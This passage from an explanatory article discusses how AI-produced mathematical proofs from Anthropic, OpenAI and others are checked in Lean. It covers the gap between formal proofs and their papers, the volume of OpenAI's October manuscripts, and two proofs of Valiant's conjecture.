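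### Translation and understanding

Masullo or someone else could translate the draft into Lean. Until recently this would have been impractical for a proof of that length, since Hales estimated that formalising his proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. Translation now seems to take much less work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The formal proof has about 13 million lines.

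Such lengths may be a poor guide to the argument itself. Леви writes in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, citing the journal *Science*, that Luke Sernau, another Anthropic researcher, has reportedly cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 300,000. Still, 300,000 lines of Lean are far too many for a referee to read.

If translation becomes easy enough, a referee could check an informal proof by formalising it and running the kernel. A failed translation would be hard to interpret, though, because the proof might be wrong or the translator might have been unable to fill a gap that an expert could fill. A successful translation could also repair the proof or replace it with a different one. The kernel would then certify the theorem without showing that the original argument was valid.

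Certifying a proof also doesn't mean anyone understands it. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has repeated the checks and published a draft explanation of the methods. Other mathematicians have started a project on Terence Tao's blog to turn the proof into readable text.

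Official recognition takes longer than either kind of checking. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the proof, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### A formal proof that doesn't match its paper

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, shows that Lean code doesn't always match the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released both on 8 September 2026. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the code doesn't correspond to what the paper says. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI considers it possible that its models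 found two distinct proofs.

If Hansen is right, the theorem is true and has a valid formal proof, but no program has checked the argument in the paper. The paper could still have a fatal gap, so someone who wants to learn the method from it has to read it critically.

The model produced its solution in 88 hours. Two months later, mathematicians were still trying to follow it. Meanwhile, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem, on the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof.

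OpenAI has released no argument for another of its claims. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, has a sound mathematical foundation. The proof is 1,147 pages long. A committee of five physicists has it and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it, so nobody outside the committee can check the claim.

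### The October manuscripts

Most of the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 have had much less scrutiny. They address at least 372 problems, 127 of them with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). That is 34%, whereas Infobae reported 42% of main results, perhaps because the two counted results differently. For the rest, readers have only the informal proof, and many of the papers are more than 100 pages long.

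OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and used an average of about three hours of computation for each solution. Mathematicians will probably need years to work out exactly what the agents achieved. For these proofs, a model seems to find an argument much faster than a person can check it. Expert referees therefore can't keep up, though this doesn't show that checking is harder than finding for the model itself.

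The large number of attempts also makes errors more likely to get through. Suppose 300 of 4,000 attempts are valid, and an internal checker accepts all of these and only 2% of the 3,700 flawed ones. It then accepts 74 flawed proofs, about a fifth of everything it accepts. OpenAI hasn't said which problems its agents failed to solve, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. Lean removes the problem for the results with formal proofs, provided the formal statements are right.

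OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 722 manuscripts by the time thezvi (2026) reviewed the release in *New Math from OpenAI*. None of the three had a Lean proof. We would expect this if formal checking works, but we can't infer much from three withdrawals about how many errors remain, because a flaw leads to a withdrawal only once someone has found it.

### Two proofs of Valiant's conjecture

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both formulas have many more terms. Mathematicians know shortcuts for calculating the determinant. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications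 needed to calculate it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

Both companies supplied Lean versions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers have accepted Anthropic's, but there was no public evidence of a full independent review by mathematicians. Anthropic states in its documentation that no human mathematician has checked its 70-page proof, and warns that Lean doesn't establish whether the formal statements capture everything the paper claims.

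Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities examined both the statement and the proof. For Valiant's conjecture, the main task left before people can rely on the theorem is to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture. This should take much less work than refereeing the 70-page paper, although anyone who wants to know whether the paper's argument is valid still has to read it. Two companies reached the same conclusion, which makes the conjecture more likely to be true but doesn't show that either paper's proof is valid.

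Other claimed proofs have been checked less. Google Research has published what it describes as a proof that a fast method for factoring large numbers always works, but Леви notes that nobody had independently verified it. He also cites a count by the website MLQ.ai in which the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 claimed proofs by 30 November. The others may be correct, but they appeared faster than the community could check them.
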